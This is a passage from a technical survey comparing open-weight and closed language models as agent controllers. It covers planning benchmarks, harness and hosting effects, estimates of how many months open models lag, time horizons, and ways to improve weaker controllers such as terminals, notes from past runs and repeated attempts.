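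The exact percentages are unreliable because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of the household tasks with no plan and 48% with a plan in its prompt. When the harness made it carry out its plan by enforcing a hierarchy of subgoals, it completed 84% with the same actions available. The gain on the software bugs was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

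The search mode did even better on the household tasks, at 92%, but part of that gain comes from getting several attempts at each task. Extra attempts also explain most of the apparent benefit of matching the plan type to the task. Choosing the best of the three other modes for each household task with perfect hindsight would have brought DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 90%, while retrying the hierarchy three times brought it to 96%.

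Grading the plans would not have revealed any of this. Another model gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash's unenforced plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 and its search plans 2.53. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.18. If a task fails despite a sensible plan, the developer should therefore check the harness before the planner.

### Planning ahead and choosing the next step

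A controller may be good at writing a whole plan but bad at deciding what to do halfway through, or the reverse. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on mathematics problems. In the whole-plan test, the model listed the steps and the skill each one needed, and a judge model compared the list with a reference solution. In the next-step test, the model saw the first 20%, 50% or 80% of a solution and had to say what came next.

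| Model | Weights | Whole plan | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 85.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 84.0 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 76.1 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 66.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 44.3 | 46.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 8.3 | 29.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 beat one of the three closed models on whole plans and two of them on next steps. No other open model approached the closed models on whole plans.

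Six of the eleven models scored lower on the next step and five scored higher, so the results don't support Kuang and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all models do much worse on it. The two columns also use different measures, so GPT-5.2's drop from 85 to 41 does not mean that it is half as good at choosing a next step. It is safer to compare models within a column.

GLM-4.7's score of 8.3 is also suspiciously low for a model that solves 96% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. Kuang and colleagues observed that models tend to skip the steps and go straight to a final answer, so GLM-4.7 may have solved the problems instead of planning how to solve them.

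*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested plans by running them. It used 650 office procedures, each with several sets of inputs, and gave every model the same 64 tools. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow before seeing the inputs, and software ran it without further help from the model. In the other, the model chose each action after seeing the previous result. The score averages how well the run matched a reference run and whether it made the right changes, such as updating the correct record. The results below are for models running without extended reasoning.

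| Controller | Weights | Plan in advance | Step by step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 46.4 | 63.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 28.6 | 53.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 28.1 | 50.1 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 27.0 | 59.0 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 19.2 | 62.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 10.1 | 50.8 | 40.7 |

Every model did better working step by step than planning in advance. The gap between open and closed models depends almost entirely on which method they use. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 5 by 27 points when it planned in advance and by about one point when it worked step by step.

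Much of that 27-point gap probably comes from plans that could not run. With a plan written in advance, 61% of GLM-5.2's runs produced nothing that could be scored, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 5. Liu and colleagues found that when three smaller open models revised their plans, 93% of the improvement came from turning invalid plans into valid ones. Most of the invalid plans had wrong tool settings or referred incorrectly to the result of an earlier step. A model can make these mistakes even when it knows the right order of steps, and an agent working step by step can correct them when it sees an error.

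The gap between the two styles did not shrink steadily as models got larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 36 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 28 at 7 billion and 37 at 72 billion. Reasoning raised the score for plans made in advance in four of eight models and lowered it in the other four. Claude Opus 5 gained 13 points, which narrowed its gap to 8.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 10.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* that agents with a full plan can be just as accurate as agents that plan one step at a time. The agents in that paper could replan when something went wrong, but the agents here could not.

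### Two planning abilities

"Planning" may also cover more than one skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models 1,040 formal planning puzzles of eight types. They then used a statistical method from educational testing to work out how many separate abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, in a model where

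P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is the model's level on one ability, b is how much of that ability the puzzle demands, and σ turns the difference between θ and b into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, being strong in one ability cannot make up for being weak in the other.

The first ability is to identify which actions are possible now and what each would change. The second is to assess the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach the goal. In the restaurant example, the controller needs the first to determine whether it can book a particular table, and the second to determine whether any restaurant could meet the budget, allergy and wheelchair requirements together. A controller that lacks the second could keep trying bookings when it should tell the user that the request is impossible.

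The first ability improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while the second stayed roughly flat. Huang and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. On puzzles about whether a situation could ever arise, Qwen3.5-27B got 57% right with ordinary reasoning and 70% when it was given a complete list of reachable situations. It got only 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list, usually because its code described the puzzle incorrectly.

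The list didn't help much on the other two types of puzzle that relied on the second ability. One rose from 7% to 10%, and the other fell slightly. So failing to list the possibilities is only part of the problem. The study tested no closed models and none above 27 billion parameters, so it can't show whether closed controllers, or the largest open ones, have the same weakness.

### Swapping one part at a time

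A developer can use the same approach on a working system by changing one part, rerunning the same tasks and comparing. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks:

1. **Look at how each failed run ended.** Wang and colleagues searched 58 runs of a hand-built agent system and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human labels blamed an agent other than the controller in 21 of the 25. A better planner would not have prevented those crashes.
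2. **Change the host.** Run the same open model on trusted hardware, at the precision its developer recommends. If the score rises, the original host was at fault.
3. **Change the harness.** Keep the model and use software that enforces the plan, or that shows the controller fewer tools at once. A large gain, like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in the household, points to poor harness fit.
4. **Supply a correct plan.** Write down the steps and their order, but leave out specialist facts. If the agent now succeeds, its planning was the problem.
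5. **Supply the specialist facts.** Remove the plan and give the controller the domain knowledge it would need. If this helps and the plan didn't, the controller lacked domain skill.
6. **Change the size.** Try a larger model from the same family and generation, with the same reasoning setting. Only after that is it informative to swap an open model for a closed one.

Steps 4 and 5 are easy to mix up. The expert plans in Guo and colleagues' research test contained facts from the source papers, so a model given one of those plans would have received domain knowledge too. A longer prompt can also change a model's behavior just by being longer. Huang and colleagues checked for this by adding irrelevant text of the same length, which made no difference.

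Every rerun should include the tasks that succeeded the first time, because agents' results vary between runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would pass about half of its failed tasks on a second try, even if nothing had changed. Suppose a controller completes 20 of 50 tasks before a swap and 29 after it, with 12 tasks changing from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. If the swap had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the swap probably helped. A change of only two or three tasks would be very weak evidence of an effect.

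The combined effect of two swaps may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Enforcing a wrong plan does little good, as does correcting a plan that the harness lets the agent ignore. When neither change helps alone, the two are worth trying together.

### Faulty hosting of open models

Many developers rent access to open models from hosting companies, and two hosts can offer different services under the same model name. For *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied 29 hosts in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. List prices were fairly similar, but speed, context length, support for standard request formats and error handling varied more. The researchers work for the company whose service collected the data, and they did not measure the quality of the answers.

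Differences between hosts can easily look like planning failures. If a host allows less text than the developer expects, the controller may lose early instructions. If the host handles tool requests badly, a correct next step may fail, and if it returns the wrong error code, the harness may not retry.

Hosts can also save money by quantizing a model, or storing its weights with fewer bits. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may do this without telling users. The loss of accuracy varies widely. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), quantization cut the tool-calling accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B, with reasoning off, from 62.3% to 16.8%. Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on, fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, but the second model is also almost seven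 times larger.

Small drops in per-step reliability compound over a long task. If a bad host lowers a controller's success rate from 98% to 97% per step, the controller's chance of completing all 32 steps of a task falls from 52% to 38%, assuming the steps are independent. A comparison with a closed model would then overstate how far behind the open model is.

A developer can check a host by sending it fixed prompts with randomness turned off and comparing its output with that of a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) tested several public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way and found that three diverged from the reference more than the others did. This doesn't prove that those hosts were degrading the model, since a harmless difference in how they format prompts can have the same effect. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) uses a stricter design, changing the software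 that runs the model while keeping the weight precision and graphics card the same. Developers can run this test on their own hardware, but they need the host's help to run it on a rented model.

Closed models are harder to check because there is no public copy to compare them with. The *compar:IA* team could not tell whether a closed model had produced an answer alone or the company's servers had also used tools or passed the request to another model. The team's early comparisons may also have favored closed models because the site ran its open models without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), while closed models typically came with one.

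## Measuring how many months open models lag

Several groups measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take the best open-weight model, find out when a closed model first reached the same level, and count the months in between. Developers can use this lag to estimate how long they will wait for an open model to match a current closed one, which they can't do from a ten-point lead on SwarmBench.

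Estimates of the lag differ by a factor of two or three. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it at about eight. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best open model from a US company.

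Estimates of the lag can differ this much even for a single model. DeepSeek's own test results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to match the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave a lag of 2.2 months. CAISI matched it to GPT-5, which gave a lag of eight months.

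### One scale for models that took different tests

Models rarely take exactly the same tests, and a test stops being informative once most models score near 100%. Epoch AI and CAISI deal with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. In CAISI's version, each model is a student and each benchmark task is an exam question:

P(model i solves task j) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

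θ is the model's ability, as in the formula for the two planning abilities, and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that together best fit its results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

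CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so going from 50% to 75% triples them. GPT-5.5 got 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

times as high. What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

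| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

On work that DeepSeek V4 Pro already does reliably, the stronger model adds little.

To convert the score gap into months, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with older models. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines also show a lead of roughly eight months, but they compare US models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The two comparisons overlap here because the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested was open.

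Epoch AI's index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses one score per benchmark instead of one per task. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula also has a slope, α, for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best closed model was 8 points ahead of the best open one on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. How much this gap affects scores depends on the benchmark's slope, α. Eight extra points would raise a score from 50% to 84% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope (α = 0.21), but only from 50% to 65% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope (α = 0.08).

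Epoch AI calculated the lag separately for each day of that period:

1. Find the open model with the highest score so far.
2. Find the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better.
3. Count the days since then.

The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly" better. Epoch AI refitted its index on many random resamples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the proprietary model in at least 5% of them. This gave the average lag of four months. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the proprietary model's, the average rose to six months.

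Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Under the strict rule, it was at least five months behind at release. Under the lenient rule, it probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because both scores are uncertain by several points. The lenient rule also makes open models look closer when there is less test data, because it is then harder to show that a closed model is significantly better.

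### Public and private tests

Anyone can download a public test's questions, so the questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can practise on similar tasks. The owner of a private test withholds its questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on some of CAISI's tests than on others. The last column below gives GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek V4 Pro's, calculated from their scores.

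| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | Private | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Drawn from a university's platform | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

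All of these ratios are well below 12.5, because averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks them. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for a score of 50%. GPT-5.5, with 12.5 times the odds on every task, would score about 79%, and the odds ratio between the two scores would be only 3.7.

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test programming, but the odds ratio is three times as high on PortBench, which is private. This may mostly mean that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models from good ones, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, shows nearly the same pattern, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that public tests overstate the ability of open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed furthest on the hacking challenges, which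 CAISI doesn't list among its held-out tests.

*How far behind are open models?* offers broader evidence, from eight private and nine public benchmarks. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds when it came out on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements produced the figures of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

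These figures are rough, for several reasons:

- Few benchmarks had tested every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings were believable, and the team overruled it only to accept more of them.
- Many of the older public scores came from the models' own developers.
- OpenAI funded one of the private tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. This could raise OpenAI's scores and make the lag look longer.
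- To protect their questions, some owners of private tests run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting would also make the lag look longer.
- All three tests in the study's "reasoning" group, which has the longest lags, are private. The effect of secrecy is therefore hard to separate from the effect of subject.

CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented graphics cards with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

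Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suggests how open models could keep up on familiar tests but fall behind elsewhere. The leading US companies pay large sums for new training tasks, which trailing labs can buy later at a steep discount. Open labs can then match the leaders on any skill that has a well-known benchmark. Lambert expects them to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the training data is private. But Lambert rejects the idea that Chinese labs are close only because they train for the tests.

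Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a strong counterexample from a fully private test of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs from thousands of files. The open Kimi K3 scored 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work with public tasks, Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but Kimi K3 seems to trail by less on the private test than on the public one, the reverse of the usual pattern.

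Since results vary this much, anyone could make the measured lag long or short by choosing the right tests. CAISI's eight-month estimate is open to this objection because its report highlights benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also noted how far CAISI's assessment was from DeepSeek's own. CAISI replies that it committed to its suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results.

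This reply deals with cherry-picking after the fact, but a suite chosen in advance can still favor one side. The suite also changes between reports, since CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking used different hacking tests. Equal weighting of fields can give single tests a large influence. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each among the nine in the DeepSeek report, but if the weighting applied to those nine alone, the two tests would make up 40% of the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind on both. Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private. Eight months is a fair summary of the lag across CAISI's suite, but the same results show almost no lag in competition mathematics.

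### When the count starts and stops

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as another item-response estimate. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is unsuitable for comparisons over time because its tests keep changing. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026.

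On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. The lag depends on which date one counts to:

| Event | Date | Days after Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot unveils Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | 52 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | November 4 | 64 |
| Raschka's count | December 3 | 93 |

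*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the first date. That date is too early for anyone who needs to run the model on their own computers, because nobody could download it until 12 days later.

The lag is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, which normally gives a higher number. For example, if a new leading open model appeared every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on release, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109.

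All these counts give the age of the closed models that open ones can match today. A developer deciding whether to wait needs to know when an open model will match today's best closed one. As of December 3, no open model had reached the 368 points this required. The 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 may take longer than 93 days to close. Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are only 14 points apart, yet the closed models that first matched them came out 84 days apart.

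The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in July in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six. The lag was shorter than before, but Mowshowitz wrote that "the months are denser now".

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, come closer to a forward-looking measure. They measure how long open models took to pass closed models that began a new era. Open models took 8.5 months to pass o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 and 6 months, respectively, to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from the start of what the paper calls the agentic era. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and they chose the starting points themselves.

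Others see different trends. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, while yaroslavvb finds that it has shrunk since December 2024. Their different start dates may help explain the disagreement between the last two. By yaroslavvb's count, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was only 4.3 months behind a few weeks later. Starting the trend line at R1 instead of V3 can easily turn a falling trend into a rising one.

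Extending such lines into the future is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended one from the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka counted 93 on that day. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

These counts also leave out closed models that the public can't use. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5, if Anthropic finished training the related Mythos model in mid-February. If that model was already as good as Claude Fable 5, Amazon Ergo was about 290 days behind Anthropic's best internal model, rather than 177. Open developers also take time to release their models, so the gap between the laboratories' internal models would be somewhat smaller than 290 days.

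### Time horizons

A four-month lag is a larger gap in capability when models are improving quickly. To allow for this, some researchers convert months into a difference in the length of task that models can handle. The usual measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR developed and describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and security, and records how long they take. It runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

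A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can handle, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The agent also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

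METR tested six open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025. The models are obsolete, but this is still one of the few direct comparisons of time horizons. These are some of its results, with closed models for comparison:

| Model | Weights | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | September 2024 | 5 min | 2–11 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Closed | October 2024 | 29 min | 13–58 min |
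| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | 39 min | 18–82 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | January 2025 | 27 min | 14–51 min |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 92 min | 46–169 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | May 2025 | 31 min | 13–64 min |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1-0528, with an estimated horizon of 31 minutes, was just under six months behind o1, the first closed model to pass that mark. But the intervals are wide, and the lag would be six weeks if the true horizon were 64 minutes or eleven months if it were 13. METR also spent only about one working day per model trying to elicit its best performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so the open models may have been capable of more.

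METR has measured few open models since. Its update log up to May 2026 lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and no open models after that. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2 Thinking a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was eight months older. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes tests relevant to the risks of autonomous AI. Testing open models also requires a host that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

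The measure is also reaching its limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks, but the newest models could already do most of them, and METR now treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models are getting harder to measure.

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, and a doubling time of 5.5 months for the horizon of closed models. Together these give

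2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 = 1.74

so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model's horizon is 12 hours, the open model's is about seven.

The estimated lag in months depends on the doubling time used. New tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The table applies both doubling times to three of the lags in this section.

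| Lag | Task-length ratio, doubling every 5.5 months | Task-length ratio, doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 months (CAISI) | 2.7 | 3.6 |

By definition, a model fails half the tasks whose length equals its horizon, and it fails many shorter ones too. Mozilla treats the horizon as a sharp cutoff when it sums up its result by saying that either model does the job under eight hours and neither does past twelve.

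Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, which is faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that forecast deserves little weight because METR's data include so few open models.

### Which of these measures test agents

Much of the evidence on lag comes from models answering questions, which a controller does only as part of its job. The measures differ in how much agent work they include:

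- **Epoch AI's general index** combines many kinds of benchmark into one score, so its four months is not a lag for agents. Its separate index for hacking puts open models six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- **CAISI** ran three of its nine benchmarks with an agent that could take actions: SWE-bench Verified, PortBench and the hacking challenges. All models used the same simple harness.
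- **The 17-benchmark study** includes METR's time horizons and Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a command line. Most of the others are sets of questions or puzzles.
- **Raschka's count** rests on Artificial Analysis' tests. In the company's current Intelligence Index, tasks done with files, apps, code or a command line carry about 60% of the weight, though the Progress Index may weight them differently.
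- **Cloutier and colleagues** used only agent tasks for their latest era, covering software, web research and customer service in banking.

The agent-heavy measures give mixed results on whether open models do better or worse as agents. Cloutier and colleagues' figures of 4.8 and 6 months are close to Epoch AI's general figure, and Kimi K3 was only weeks behind on Artificial Analysis' private office tasks. But two of the three agent tests in CAISI's evaluation show some of the largest gaps. Scores also don't always reflect what matters in daily use. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work.

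An overall lag barely reflects some weaknesses that would hurt a controller, such as losing early facts. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% at finding several facts in a million-token text.

None of these measures isolates how well a model directs subagents, but Xiong and colleagues' test of controllers allows a rough estimate. The open GLM-5.2 scored just above GPT-5.4 and just below GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models in March and April 2026, and GLM-5.2 followed in June, which suggests a lag of two to three months. The scores are so close that their order could easily be chance, and the lag would be longer if an older, untested closed model could have matched GLM-5.2, which is possible.

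## Making a weaker model a better controller

A developer with an open controller can get better results without waiting for the next release. In rough order of effort, the options are to improve the harness, give the controller notes from past runs, let it try each task several times, or train it further. Some of these methods still use closed models. For example, a small open controller that passes the hard parts to GPT-5 still depends on OpenAI's prices and terms.

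### Better tools and a separate planner

How an agent accesses its tools can matter as much as which model it uses. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks, such as ordering equipment or correcting an invoice, across three business platforms. Agents used either ready-made tools, a web browser, or a terminal in which they wrote their own commands to the platform. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

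| Model | Weights | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 23.4% | 25.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 31.9% | 34.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

With a terminal, Qwen3.6-27B completed far more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with ready-made tools, at about half the cost ($0.058 a task against $0.11). The ready-made tools were easy to beat, though. On one platform, they offered no way to do 210 of the 330 tasks.

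The terminal helped the closed model even more, widening Gemini's lead over Qwen from 5 points with ready-made tools to 23. The ready-made tools had held back every model. In the building-energy tests by Jiang and colleagues, a better harness had instead narrowed the gap, probably because the poor one mostly held back the weaker models.

Adding a separate planner helped less. Bechard and colleagues had one copy of a model explore the platform and write a plan, and a second copy carry it out. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate from 72.7% to 74.8% and its cost from $0.56 to $0.80 per task, an extra cost of about $11 for each additional task completed. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 0.1 percentage points.

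Sonnet's gain is small enough to be chance, but it was larger, 6.8 points, on the platform with the most multi-step work. There the planner sometimes looked up what a field meant before the second copy filled it in. On another platform, the planner lowered Opus's score by 4 points. The weaker model in this comparison is still a strong closed model, and Bechard and colleagues did not test the planner with Gemma or Qwen, so the result is only indirect evidence that planners help weak open controllers.

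### Notes from past runs

An agent usually starts each task with no memory of the previous one. Bechard and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep a folder of notes as it worked through the tasks in order. Its success rate rose by 5.3, 3.4 and 1.6 points on the three platforms. On the platform with the 3.4-point gain, the cost per task also fell by 44%, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how things worked.

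Most of the notes recorded traps, such as a setting that did the opposite of what its name suggested. On the platform where notes raised Sonnet's success rate by 3.4 points, access to the official documentation lowered it by 6.3 points, because the agent spent much of its effort reading pages written for people using the website.

One model's experience can also help another. In SwarmExp, Gao and colleagues took records of GPT-5.4 controlling subagents on SwarmBench and had a language model summarise them into three kinds of note:

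- workflows for a type of task, including how to split it and combine the results;
- short practical tips, such as how to avoid collecting the same information twice;
- profiles of the subagent models, with their strengths and weaknesses.

The harness adds these notes to the controller's prompt without any retraining. Gao and colleagues tried this on four of the eight SwarmBench tasks: long documents, software failures, survey articles and web-search tables. The averages below are calculated from their results.

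| Controller | Weights | Without notes | With GPT-5.4's notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36.4 | 40.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 29.4 | 33.5 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 27.5 | 28.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 23.8 | 27.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 25.5 | 29.8 | 4.3 |

With notes, Qwen3.5-397B closed more than half of its gap to GPT-5.4 running without notes. But GPT-5.4 gained just as much from its own notes, so the gap stayed at 7 points when both models had them. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on unfamiliar work.

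Notes from the wrong task can do harm. Gao and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 notes from one task while it worked on another:

| Source of the notes | Survey article | Table from web searches |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 40.5 | 19.1 |
| Long documents | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| Software failures | 46.9 | 18.5 |
| Survey articles | 51.4 | 15.1 |
| Web-search tables | 41.3 | 23.6 |

Notes of every kind helped at least a little with the survey article. Only notes about web searches helped with web searches, and notes about long documents cut the web search score by 40%. A developer who reuses notes should therefore sort them by task and check that they help.

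The profiles of subagent models contributed the most. Removing them lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. They are also the notes that go out of date when the developer replaces a subagent.

An open controller using SwarmExp still relies on closed models, because GPT-5.4 supplied the experience and four of the six subagent models were closed. A developer could build the same kind of notes from an open model's runs, as Sonnet did from its own, but Gao and colleagues did not test how good those notes would be.

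### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

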